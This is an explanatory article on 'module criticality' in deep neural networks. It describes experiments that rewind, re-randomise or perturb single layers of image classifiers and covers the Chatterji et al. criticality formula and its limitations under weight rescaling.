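# Critical modules in deep networks and what they mean for generalisation

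## What does it mean for one part of a network to matter more than another?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long chain of simple calculations. The chain is made up of parts, called modules, each with its own adjustable numbers. A module is critical if resetting, removing or disturbing it, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, greatly reduces performance, and non-critical if the same damage has little effect. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) introduced this use of the word. Its experiments reset single layers of trained image classifiers to their state before training and found that the effect differed sharply between layers. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in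 the generalization of deep networks*, then quantified criticality and asked whether it helps to explain why some networks do better than others on new data.

### From random weights to a trained network

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, passed through a fixed nonlinear function. This is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. One of the networks in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection. It has three fully connected layers of 256 outputs each, followed by a final layer with ten outputs, one for each digit. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the first layer alone has 784 × 256, or about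 200,000, weights.

Before training, each weight is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, whose spread depends on the type of layer and its number of inputs and outputs. If all the weights in a layer started equal, its outputs would receive the same corrections and stay identical. Training then repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Researchers often save the weights after each epoch as checkpoints. Checkpoint 0 holds the initial random weights.

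Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong in a separate set not used in training. A network generalises if it does well on the separate set, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. It is not obvious why this gap should ever be small. Chatterji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with only 50,000 training images. Networks this large can fit randomly assigned labels, from which there is nothing general to learn. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) starts from the puzzle that the same kind of network can memorise random labels and also generalise well on real data.

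Image classifiers rely mostly on convolutions, layers that apply the same small grids of weights, often 3 × 3, at every position of an image. A pattern such as an edge therefore produces the same response wherever it lies. The layer's inputs and outputs are stacks of image-like grids called channels, and each pair of input and output channels has its own grid of weights. A 3 × 3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, however large the image.

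Very deep stacks of layers are hard to train, so most modern networks use residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the layers inside the block compute F(x) from an input x, the block passes on x + F(x), so information gets through even if F(x) is useless or zero. Residual networks, or ResNets, are image classifiers that consist mostly of such blocks. In a few blocks the data change size, and the shortcut that carries x needs a small convolution to give x the right shape for the addition. Damaging a residual block usually leaves a path around it, whereas damaging a layer in a plain stack breaks the only path from input to output.

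Today's language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces (tokens) and carry a list of numbers for each. A transformer block contains an attention unit and a feed-forward unit, each normally with its own residual connection. For each token, the attention unit calculates how much to draw on each of the other tokens available to it, and mixes in their information accordingly. The feed-forward unit is a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. Some large models replace the single feed-forward unit with many alternatives, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

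### Where one module ends and the next begins

A module is a part of a network with its own weights. This definition doesn't specify a size, and researchers have divided networks into modules in different ways.

Chatterji and colleagues treat a network as a computation graph and define a module as a node that performs a linear transformation. In their experiments, this is a single convolution or fully connected layer, without the activation function that follows it. Zhang and colleagues instead reset a whole residual block at a time in their ResNet experiments. Each block contains two convolutions in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and three in the deeper versions. Their method divides a ResNet-18 into ten parts (an opening convolution, eight blocks and a final classification layer), while the definition used by Chatterji and colleagues divides it into 21, counting the convolutions on the shortcuts.

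Maini and colleagues used even larger units for some of their networks. To keep their plots readable, they grouped the layers of a ResNet-50 by the size of image the layers process, and one group can contain six residual blocks with three convolutions each. In a vision transformer, which is a transformer for images, they grouped the layers by transformer block, so each group includes both attention and feed-forward units.

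Resetting a whole block can give a different result from resetting one layer inside it. Suppose a residual block contains two convolutions. If both are reset, the block adds an untrained F(x) to an intact x, and if F(x) is small, the later layers' outputs may hardly change. If only the first is reset, the second keeps its trained weights but receives an input unlike any it received in training, so its output may be small or large. The two tests may therefore disagree. A block can also be critical because of only one of its convolutions, and resetting the whole block doesn't show which one.

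Layers can also be too coarse a unit. Maini and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons (single outputs of a layer, or single channels in a convolution) whose removal changes a network's answer on one training example. For memorised examples, removing around five neurons was often enough, and these were scattered over several layers. Resetting one layer at a time would not have identified them. A claim that part of a network is critical is therefore incomplete without the size of that part.

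### Ways of disturbing a module

Four interventions recur in the experiments.

- Rewinding puts one module's weights back to the values they had at the start, or at an earlier point, of training.
- Re-randomising replaces one module's weights with freshly drawn random values.
- Ablation removes a module's contribution, either by skipping the module or by replacing its output with zero, with an average, or with the value it had for another input.
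- Added noise shifts each of a module's weights by a small random amount.

Suppose a network has three layers, with starting weights A₀, B₀ and C₀ and trained weights A, B and C. Rewinding the middle layer to the start produces the network (A, B₀, C). Re-randomising it produces (A, B′, C), where B′ is a new draw from the same distribution as B₀. The two tests can give different results, even though B₀ and B′ are both random and contain nothing from the training data. Layers A and C were trained alongside a middle layer that started at B₀ and may not have moved far from it, while B′ was not used in their training.

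Ablation tests something different from rewinding. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) presents resetting a layer as ablation extended to a whole layer. The two methods are related, but a rewound module still processes its input and passes on the result, while an ablated module outputs nothing, a constant, or a signal from a different input. In a residual block with an identity shortcut, setting F(x) to zero is the same as skipping the block.

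In the basic experiment, Zhang and colleagues evaluate the mixture of trained and reset weights without retraining the network. Retraining would test how easily something else could replace the module, rather than what the module was contributing. Maini and colleagues ran that experiment separately.

Whether a module counts as critical also depends on how performance is measured and how much it must fall. Zhang and colleagues measure test error and state that no universal threshold separates a negligible rise from a serious one; they rely on the contrast in their results being clear enough without one. They first called non-critical layers "ambient" but changed the term to "robust" in the journal version, *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2022). Chatterji and colleagues base their measure on training error. Maini and colleagues deliberately mislabel 10% of the training images, then track accuracy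 separately on the correctly labelled and mislabelled ones to see whether a layer supports accuracy on one group, the other or both.

Physicists use "criticality" in an unrelated sense, for a phase transition in whole networks. In *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026), for example, the critical line marks the random starting weights at which the distance between two inputs neither grows nor shrinks with depth. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) uses "critical periods" in another sense, for early stretches of training in which a temporary defect in the input, such as blurred images, does lasting harm.

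### Two meanings of "matters for generalisation"

Suppose a network has a training error of 0% and a test error of 5%, and rewinding one module raises them to 40% and 43%. The module mattered for performance on new data, since test error rose by 38 points, but the generalisation gap shrank from 5 points to 3.

Test error is training error plus the gap, so a change in test error is the sum of the changes in those two. Here the damage raised training error by 40 points and narrowed the gap by 2, so test error rose by 38. The network got worse at its task on training and new examples alike, but its remaining ability carried over to new examples no less well than before. Saying that a module "matters for generalisation" could mean that damaging it raises test error, or that the module helps keep the gap small. Only the first is true in this example, where the module was, if anything, making the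 gap slightly wider.

Rewinding a module can raise training error while lowering test error. Suppose a tenth of the training labels are wrong and a network has fitted every label, giving it a training error of 0% and a test error of 20%. Rewinding one module then makes the network give the mislabelled images their true labels. Training error rises to 10%, because those answers don't match the recorded labels. Test error falls to 14%, so the module was making the network worse on new data, and the gap between the two errors shrinks from 20 points to 4.

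Something like this does occur. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes networks trained for so long that their test accuracy had fallen from an earlier peak. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, rewinding only the last layer to an earlier epoch recovered a significant fraction of the lost accuracy, and rewinding the final two layers of ResNet-18 had a similar effect. It is less clear where such layers usually are, so it would be unwise to assume any particular location. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) also reports a recovery from rewinding the final convolution, while *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the recovery to early layers and reports none from later ones. Maini and colleagues find that the layers that matter for mislabelled examples are generally not the last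 ones and vary with the network and the task.

Maini and colleagues also produced the separation deliberately. They trained networks in which some neurons were always active and others were active only when particular training examples came up. Switching off the example-specific neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, measured against their wrong labels, from 99% to 3%, with a minor effect on the correctly labelled ones. It also narrowed the generalisation gap, partly because a network that stops reproducing wrong labels has a higher training error by definition. Because the neurons had their roles by design, the experiment shows that it is possible to separate the two contributions, but not that ordinary training keeps them in separate places.

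A small generalisation gap does not by itself mean that a network performs well. Chatterji and colleagues give the extreme example of a network whose weights stay at their starting values. It does equally badly on training and new examples, so its gap is close to zero. With ten equally common classes, its error would typically be about 90% on both. They therefore limit their theory to networks with very low training error, where the gap nearly equals the test error and a small gap does mean good performance.

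Rewinding a critical module takes a network out of that regime. When Chatterji and colleagues rewound the modules of a ResNet-18 one at a time, training error and test error rose for broadly the same modules. We would expect this if a critical module carries out part of the computation that every input needs. To learn how rewinding changes the gap between the two errors, we have to measure both before and after rewinding.

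## What happens when one layer is put back to its starting weights?

Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier for 100 epochs. They then rewound each layer of each trained network, one at a time, to a series of checkpoints, starting with the initial weights, and measured the test error each time. They did not retrain the networks after rewinding, so each test took only one pass through the test images, even for a network with 152 layers.

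The results form a grid, with layers along one side and checkpoints along the other. Each cell gives the test error of the trained network after one layer is returned to its weights at one checkpoint. The grid also includes the error after re-randomising each layer and the error of the whole network at each checkpoint. At checkpoint 0, the whole network performs at chance. If the trained network still works well with one layer taken from checkpoint 0, its accuracy does not depend on what training changed in that layer. The layer may still have influenced what the other layers learned during training.

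### Fully connected networks and VGG networks

In the MNIST classifier with three layers of 256 outputs and a final ten-output layer, only the first layer was sensitive to rewinding. Any one of the other layers could go back to its starting weights with little effect on test error. But when Zhang and colleagues re-randomised any single layer, giving it a new set of random weights, the error rose to about 90%, the level of guessing. A network with five layers of 256 outputs behaved in the same way. The test loss, which also takes account of how confident each answer is, followed the same pattern as the test error.

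The first layer is also the largest, holding 60% of the 334,000 weights (excluding biases) in the network with three hidden layers. The three layers that could be rewound with little harm therefore hold only 40% of the weights, even though they make up three quarters of the layers.

Zhang and colleagues found that sensitivity dropped sharply after the first layer, which suggests that more training alone doesn't explain the first layer's sensitivity. Training calculates corrections to the weights backwards from the output, and these corrections can grow on the way, so that the earliest layers change most. But if this were the explanation, they point out, sensitivity should decline gradually from one layer to the next.

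They also varied the width of the layers, training each network five times from different random starts. For each width, they rewound every layer except the first, one at a time, and averaged the rise in error. On MNIST, the rise shrank as the layers got wider. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder to classify but has as many classes and a similar number of training images. Zhang and colleagues infer that a large network with an easy task needs to train only its first layer, while the rest can act as random mixtures of that layer's outputs. The network would then have fewer effective parameters than its size suggests. A narrow network, or one with a harder task, has to use more layers.

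The evidence for an effect of width is better than that for an effect of task difficulty, because width changed while the task stayed the same, whereas moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10 also changes how well the intact network performs. Fully connected networks do badly on CIFAR-10, and the two that Chatterji and colleagues trained had generalisation gaps of 26% and 30%. A rise in error of one percentage point means less in such a network than in one that makes hardly any mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also note that the same network is hard to compare directly across the two tasks.

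VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutions followed by a few fully connected layers, with no residual connections. The number in a name such as VGG-16 is the number of layers with weights. On CIFAR-10, many of their layers were sensitive to rewinding. As in the MNIST networks, the sensitive layers were nearer the input, while those nearer the output tolerated being reset to their starting weights.

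### Residual networks

A ResNet's residual blocks usually form four stages. From one stage to the next, the image-like grids shrink and the number of channels doubles, so the first block of a stage needs a convolution on its shortcut. Most other blocks have an identity shortcut, which passes the input on unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues rewound one block at a time and found critical blocks throughout the network, not just near the input. Each stage resembled a small VGG network, in that its earlier blocks were more sensitive to rewinding than its later ones.

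Residual blocks also responded differently from plain layers to re-randomising. If rewinding a block did little harm, re-randomising it generally did little harm too. This is probably because the shortcut carries the block's input forward unaltered, and that input outweighs whatever a robust block adds to it. This would fit earlier experiments in which researchers deleted blocks from trained ResNets with little harm. The final classification layer has no shortcut around it, and rewinding it did little harm but re-randomising it did, as with the later layers of the MNIST network.

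The pattern changed on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 categories. In ResNet-18, the smallest of the ResNets tested, many blocks with identity shortcuts became sensitive to rewinding, while the bigger networks remained more tolerant of it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller network's lower capacity, in line with their results on width. But rewinding one block also resets a larger share of the smaller network, one of eight residual blocks in ResNet-18 compared with one of 33 in ResNet-101. This difference alone may explain some of the tolerance of very deep networks.

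### Freezing or removing the tolerant blocks

If a network can do without what a block has learned, it might not need to train that block at all. To test this, Zhang and colleagues selected every residual block except the first in each stage, which is 12 of the 16 blocks in a ResNet-50. They trained one version of the network with these blocks frozen at their random starting weights and another with the blocks removed. The 2019 version of their paper gives the following results for CIFAR-10.

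| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | Blocks affected | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | None | 8.40% |
| Rewinding after training | One at a time | 9.77% on average |
| Freezing throughout training | 12 together | 11.74% |
| Removal before training | 12 together | 9.23% |

On this task, removing the 12 blocks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while freezing them at their random starting weights lowered it by more than three. This does not show that the 12 blocks do nothing in an ordinary ResNet-50. The reduced network learned the task without them, so its remaining blocks could take over work that the 12 would otherwise have shared. The average for rewinding also needs care, since it can be modest even if rewinding a few blocks does serious damage and rewinding many others does none.

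On ImageNet, removing the blocks significantly reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frozen blocks were useful there even with random weights, because they still mixed their inputs and applied a nonlinear function to the result.

The two tasks also differ for intact networks, where extra depth reduced test error on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers had errors of 8.4%, 8.5% and 8.5% on CIFAR-10, and 34.8%, 32.9% and 31.9% on ImageNet. It is not surprising that a network can work without most of its blocks on a task where adding blocks did not help.

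### Batch normalisation and weight decay

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues did not use weight decay or batch normalisation, two standard training methods. Weight decay moves every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs so that they have a standard average and spread over a batch of examples. They wanted to minimise anything that explicitly pushes the weights or the layers' outputs to change. Under weight decay, for instance, a layer would move away from its starting weights even if it learned nothing, and rewinding would then disturb it more.

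This choice made the networks less accurate. With both ingredients, ResNet-50's test error fell from 8.4% to 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.8% to 25.0% on ImageNet. The main results therefore come from networks that were much less accurate than the same designs can be, and the pattern might have been peculiar to them.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the rewinding tests on VGG-16 with weight decay and on ResNet-50 with both ingredients, and the contrast between critical and robust layers remained pronounced. Oddly, though, for many layers in ResNet-50, rewinding to the weights saved after the first epoch now did more damage than rewinding to the random start.

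A possible explanation is that the first epoch makes large, rough changes that later training partly reverses. The CIFAR-10 measurements fit this explanation, because a few layers were further from their starting weights after one epoch than at the end of training. The connection was not clear on ImageNet. Whatever the cause, a layer's tolerance of being reset does not always increase steadily with later checkpoints, and a test that uses only the starting weights would miss this.

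*How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) uses the resetting test on vision models to study the effect of the training method. It averages criticality across layers for each model and across models for each layer. It calls a layer "auxiliary" if resetting it has no significant effect.

### Rewinding several layers together

Layers that can safely be rewound one at a time generally can't be rewound together. In the MNIST network with five layers of 256 outputs, any single layer after the first could be rewound safely, but performance clearly suffered when Zhang and colleagues rewound all of these layers at once. Rewinding two out of every three layers gave slightly better results. Rewinding every other layer worked, so about half of the network could return to its starting weights at once.

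They found much the same in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Rewinding all the blocks except the first in each stage did relatively little harm to ResNet-18 but severely harmed the deeper networks, partly because that group contains four blocks in ResNet-18 and 12 in ResNet-50. In ResNet-50, rewinding only the blocks in the first and last stages was slightly less harmful, and rewinding every other block was less harmful still.

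The figure of about half is the best result from a few groupings that Zhang and colleagues chose by hand. They note that one could in principle try every grouping to find the best trade-off between accuracy and the number of layers reset. Twelve blocks can form 4,095 groups, so a systematic search might find a larger safe group.

Rewinding two layers together can cause errors even if rewinding either one alone does not. Suppose a classifier picks the class with the highest score, the correct class leads by five points, and rewinding either of two layers reduces that lead by three. After one rewinding, the correct class still leads by two points, so test error, which counts only wrong answers, does not change. If the effects simply add, rewinding both layers puts the correct class one point behind, and the answer is wrong. Alternatively, the two layers may carry the same information, so that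 each can stand in for the other. The joint experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but either would make it misleading to add up the results of single-layer tests.

In the frozen ResNet-50, the same 12 blocks kept their random weights throughout training, and the network still reached an error of 11.74% because its other layers had learned to work with them. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the other layers had trained alongside blocks that were also learning, so resetting all 12 to their starting weights after training made the network perform badly.

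Zhang and colleagues also found that, in one case, several blocks could be random at once with little loss of accuracy, even without such preparation. They built ResNets in which every residual block had an identity shortcut, with separate layers to handle the changes of size between stages. After normal training, they replaced the weights of one randomly chosen block in one or more stages with random weights drawn in advance, choosing again each time they ran the network. A network with four stages of four blocks classified 90.08% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when intact, 89.64% with one block replaced, and 88.24% with one block replaced in every stage, which made four of its 16 blocks random.

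This last experiment was meant to make the network harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that an attacker calculates to produce a wrong answer. Random replacement makes the network's behaviour less predictable. With one block replaced in every stage, accuracy rose from 8.45% to 69.09% under a weak attack, but only from zero to 5.60% under a strong one. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this a sufficient defence and expect that an attack designed for randomised classifiers might defeat it completely.

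### Rewinding single convolutions

Chatterji and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, rewinding single convolutions instead of whole blocks. The effect was still uneven. Most convolutions could go back to their starting weights without much effect on training error, but a few could not. They give the second convolution in block 1 of stage 2 as an example of a critical one.

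Chatterji and colleagues also tested whether the pattern depends on the starting weights or the training procedure. Rewinding returns a module to its starting weights, so an unusual way of choosing them could produce an unusual pattern. They first used Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that sets the spread of the random weights according to the size of the layer, and then tried Fixup, a method designed for residual networks without normalisation. Separately, they replaced the usual training procedure with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight individually. The pattern of critical and non-critical modules remained similar after both changes.

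The networks in this study also differ from those in the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues in that they used weight decay. Neither set used batch normalisation. The two studies agree, so the unevenness is unlikely to be an accident of one training recipe. Their agreement is weaker evidence about which convolution will be critical, because the checks concern a single architecture.

### Looking for a simpler way to identify critical modules

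Rewinding every module takes little compute for a small classifier, but it requires a copy of the starting weights and does not explain the result. It would be useful to recognise a critical module from its weights alone. The obvious measure to try is the distance between its starting and trained weights. A module whose weights did not change in training must be robust to rewinding, and one might expect the modules whose weights moved furthest to be the most critical.

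Zhang and colleagues measured this distance in two ways. For a layer with m weights, where θᵢ is the trained value of a weight and θᵢ⁰ its starting value, they calculated:

- the typical change, √[(1/m) Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²];
- the largest change in any single weight, max |θᵢ − θᵢ⁰|.

The typical (root-mean-square) change in a layer's weights can be much smaller than the largest change. If one weight in a layer of 100 weights changes by 1 and the others stay the same, the typical change is 0.1 and the largest is 1. If every weight changes by 0.1, both are 0.1.

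In the fully connected networks on MNIST, neither the typical nor the largest change in a layer's weights had an obvious relation to its robustness. In VGG-16, the largest change was a poor guide, because some individual weights in the later layers changed a great deal, yet those layers tolerated rewinding. The typical change did seem to track robustness, as these later layers moved less by that measure. In ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or weight decay, the critical layers had moved slightly further than the others, but this weak relation became less clear when Zhang and colleagues added both.

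*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* makes distance seem less informative than these results suggest. It summarises them by noting that later layers tended to change a lot on both measures and were still robust, but in VGG-16 this is true only of the largest change. Zhang and colleagues also state in the 2022 version of their paper that many robust layers hardly change during training. Distance therefore carries some information, but it cannot replace the rewinding test, because a layer can move a long way and remain robust.

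Chatterji and colleagues tried another measure of distance on ResNet-18. They subtracted a module's starting weights from its trained weights and calculated the operator norm of the resulting matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch an input. This measure showed no difference between critical and non-critical modules, even though it reflects the combined effect of the weight changes and not just their individual sizes. The operator norm can be large even when the typical weight has changed little, provided that the small changes work together in one direction.

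A weight matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its spectrum is the full list of stretching factors, known as singular values. Chatterji and colleagues also tracked the spectra of one critical and one non-critical module during training and found that they looked similar. If training had made the critical module amplify a few important patterns, a few of its singular values might have stood out. The comparison shows that a module can be critical without an unusual spectrum, though other pairs of modules might differ.

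Both approaches examine a module in isolation. The effect of rewinding it also depends on its input and on how later modules use its output, which cannot be determined from its weights alone. Chatterji and colleagues therefore compared the activations (the outputs inside the network) before and after rewinding. Because two layers can hold the same information in a different arrangement, comparing activations number by number can be misleading, so they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how far images that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.

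For each network, the calculation starts with a table of how similar every pair of images looks at a given layer. After centring, which removes the averages from the tables, CKA is the degree of overlap between them:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here K and L are the centred tables for the two networks, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ are their overall sizes. A value of 1 means the two tables have the same pattern, and a lower value means the networks group the images differently.

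When Chatterji and colleagues rewound a non-critical module in a ResNet-18, the activations stayed similar to those of the original network, but when they rewound a critical one, the similarity gradually declined. The non-critical result shows that the network kept much of its internal arrangement of the images as well as its answers, which could have stayed right even if the activations had changed a great deal. Comparing activations is not a shortcut for finding critical modules, because the researcher must rewind a module to produce the second network.

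## How is a module's criticality turned into a number?

Rewinding a module to its starting weights shows how badly the network does without any of the changes that training made there. This test can give the same result for two modules even if one needs nearly all of its training to work and the other needs only a tenth. Chatterji and colleagues therefore measured how far each module's weights can move back towards their starting values, and how much random noise can be added to them there, before the network makes too many mistakes. They combined the two measurements into one number, the module's criticality.

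### Moving part of the way back

The first measurement uses a mixture of old and new weights. If θ⁰ stands for a module's starting weights and θ for its trained weights, the mixture is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθ

The module has its starting weights at α = 0 and its trained weights at α = 1. At α = 0.3, each weight keeps 30% of its change from training. All other modules keep their trained weights. The mixtures lie on a straight line between the two sets of weights. Training usually follows a winding path, so most of these mixtures never occurred during it.

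When Chatterji and colleagues moved along this line in a ResNet-18, training error rose steadily as α fell, whether they moved a critical module, a non-critical one or all modules at once. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found that the loss changed steadily for some blocks of a ResNet-18, but for others it passed over a barrier, a stretch where it was higher than on either side. The results might differ because Vlaar and Frankle moved whole blocks instead of single convolutions, or because their networks used batch normalisation, which Chatterji and colleagues left out. Criticality can still be calculated when there is a barrier, because the calculation uses the error only at the chosen mixture. For the same reason, a low value does not prove that the error stays low all the way back to the initial weights.

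The second measurement adds noise to the module's weights at the chosen point on the line. Each weight gets its own random shift, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The training error, averaged over many draws, shows whether the network depends on precise values for these weights. The measure uses noise because the theory behind it bounds the error of networks with randomly perturbed weights.

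### The formula

Module criticality, μ, is the smallest value of

α²‖θ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

among all pairs of α and σ for which the average training error is at most ε. Both α and σ lie between 0 and 1, and σ must be above zero. The term ‖θ − θ⁰‖² is the squared distance between the trained and starting weights, which is the sum of the squared changes in all the module's weights. Chatterji and colleagues set the error threshold ε at 0.1, or 10% of training examples, in their main comparisons.

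The top of the fraction is the squared distance remaining between the module and its starting weights. The value is therefore low if the module can be close to its starting weights and tolerate a lot of noise there. Network criticality is the sum of these values over all modules, and Chatterji and colleagues use it to predict which networks will generalise better.

If fully rewinding a module to its initial weights keeps the training error below ε, then α = 0 is allowed and the criticality is exactly zero. The module only has to tolerate some noise, however little. All modules that pass this rewinding test at the chosen threshold therefore score zero, and the measure can rank only the modules that fail it against each other.

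For an invented example, take two modules that have each moved a squared distance of 100 from their starting weights. The first still works at α = 0.1 with noise of σ = 0.05, and this is its best pair:

0.1² × 100 / 0.05² = 400

The second needs α = 0.9, and tolerates noise of only σ = 0.01:

0.9² × 100 / 0.01² = 810,000

The second value is 2,025 times the first. The difference in α accounts for a factor of 81 and the difference in σ for a factor of 25, since the formula squares both.

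The smallest allowed α does not always give the smallest value. Suppose the first module could also go back as far as α = 0.05, but tolerated noise of only 0.01 there. That pair gives 2,500. A point further from the start, α = 0.5, might allow noise of 0.1, which also gives 2,500. The criticality is still 400, the lowest of the three values.

These numbers are fairly close to real ones, though the second module is extreme. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Chatterji and colleagues report squared distances that total 3,430 across 21 modules, an average of about 163 each. The network criticality was about 220,000. Without the factor α², the sum was about 690,000, so allowing modules to move towards their starting weights reduced the total by roughly two thirds.

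### Searching for the best pair

There is no formula for the best α and σ, so a researcher has to search for them, most simply by trying a grid of values. For each pair, a program mixes the module's weights, adds noise and measures the training error, then repeats this with fresh noise to get an average. It discards the pairs whose average error exceeds ε and keeps the smallest value given by the remaining pairs.

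With 20 values of α, 20 of σ and ten draws of noise for each pair, the search takes 4,000 passes through the training data for one module. The 21 modules of a ResNet-18 would take 84,000, far more than training the network takes. Error usually rises with noise, so for each α the program can find the largest tolerable σ by repeatedly halving the search range, in about five steps instead of 20. This cuts the total to 21,000 passes, or the equivalent of 2,100 if the program uses only a tenth of the training images. The search requires no retraining, and the program can test the modules in parallel. The training text of a large language model is far too long for even one extra pass, so only a small sample would be practical.

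Searching each module separately keeps the task manageable. With a grid of 400 pairs and 21 modules, separate searches cover 8,400 combinations, while a joint search would cover 400²¹. But each separate search leaves every other module at its trained weights, and layers that tolerate rewinding alone often fail when rewound together. Applying the best pair for every module at once could therefore push the training error far above ε. The theoretical bound in the same paper uses a joint search for this reason, but the definition of network criticality adds up the results of separate searches, so it can make a network look more tolerant of rewinding than it is.

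### Threshold, starting weights and module size

A higher threshold allows more pairs, so it can lower a module's criticality but never raise it. It can also change which of two modules is more critical. Suppose both have moved a squared distance of 100 and tolerate noise of 0.05. At a threshold of 5%, module A needs α = 0.3 and module B needs α = 0.5, so their criticalities are 3,600 and 10,000. If A fails abruptly just below α = 0.3, its criticality is still 3,600 at a threshold of 10%. If B fails gradually, it might need only α = 0.1 at that threshold, which would lower its criticality to 400.

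The paper informally describes the threshold ε as a limit on the rise in training error, but formally defines it as a limit on the error itself. For a network that gets 4% of its training examples wrong, a threshold of 10% allows a rise of ten percentage points under the informal description and six under the formal definition. Chatterji and colleagues reduced the effect of this discrepancy by training all their CIFAR-10 networks to the same training loss. They also plotted network criticality over a range of thresholds for several networks, to show whether a comparison depends on the choice of ε.

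The measure also requires the starting weights, which developers of large models rarely publish. Newly drawn random weights are not a substitute, as the re-randomising tests on MNIST showed. For a model fine-tuned from a published one, the published weights can serve as the starting weights, but the result then describes the fine-tuning and not the original training.

Network criticality also depends on how we divide the network. If we split one layer into two halves that moved equally far and are equally sensitive to noise, each half has half the layer's squared distance. If the harm from noise adds up across the halves, each can tolerate twice the noise variance σ² when the other has none. With α fixed at 1, each half then scores a quarter of the layer's original value, so the two together score half of it, even though the network has not changed. Totals are therefore comparable only between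 networks divided by the same rule.

### The same function with different weights

Two ReLU networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers turns an input x into w₂ × max(0, w₁x). If we multiply w₁ by a positive number c and divide w₂ by c, the changes cancel and every output stays the same.

The criticality of the second layer does not stay the same. Its input is now c times larger, so any noise added to w₂ has c times the effect on the output, and the layer tolerates only σ/c. With α fixed at 1 for simplicity, its value becomes

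(w₂/c − w₂⁰)² / (σ/c)² = (w₂ − cw₂⁰)² / σ²

For a whole layer the result is ‖θ − cθ⁰‖²/σ². Suppose w₂ started at 1, ended at 3 and tolerated noise of 0.1.

| c | Trained weight | Tolerated noise | Value at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 400 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 4,900 |

All four networks produce the same output for every input. As c grows, the second layer's value grows without limit, and the first layer's value can't offset this because it is never negative. Letting α vary might lower some of the values, but no term in the formula cancels c.

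This happens because the saved starting weight stayed at 1 throughout. If we also divide it by c, the distance and the tolerated noise shrink in proportion, and the value is always 400. Criticality is therefore a sensible ratio as long as the trained and starting weights are on the same scale. A network fresh from training has only one set of starting weights, so the problem arises only if someone rescales the network afterwards. Comparisons between networks are less reliable, because methods of choosing the starting weights differ in scale.

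Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to challenge a popular explanation of generalisation, that networks do well on new data if training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. They showed that the region around a ReLU network's weights can be made to look arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs. Dividing the second layer by c multiplies its curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes, by c². Any ReLU network that generalises well can therefore be rescaled into an equally good one that looks sharp by this measure.

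Dinh and colleagues objected that flatness means little until one specifies how the weights represent the function. They did not deny that the flat solutions found in practice tend to generalise better. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives a more general form of the calculation, showing that total curvature can grow exponentially along any of a broad class of weight changes that leave the loss the same.

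One reply is to scale the noise to the weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) revises module criticality by making the noise proportional to the overall size of the weight matrix. In the table above, the tolerated noise is 3.3% of the trained weight in every row, so relative noise removes the effect of c on that part of the measure, but the distance from the start would still vary with c. Relative noise also fails if someone rescales single neurons by different amounts, since a few large weights can then dominate the size of the matrix. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) raises the same objection to repaired measures of flatness.

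Neyshabur and colleagues made two other changes. They traced the path that training took as well as the straight line, and they started from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which they found worked better than starting from the final weights.

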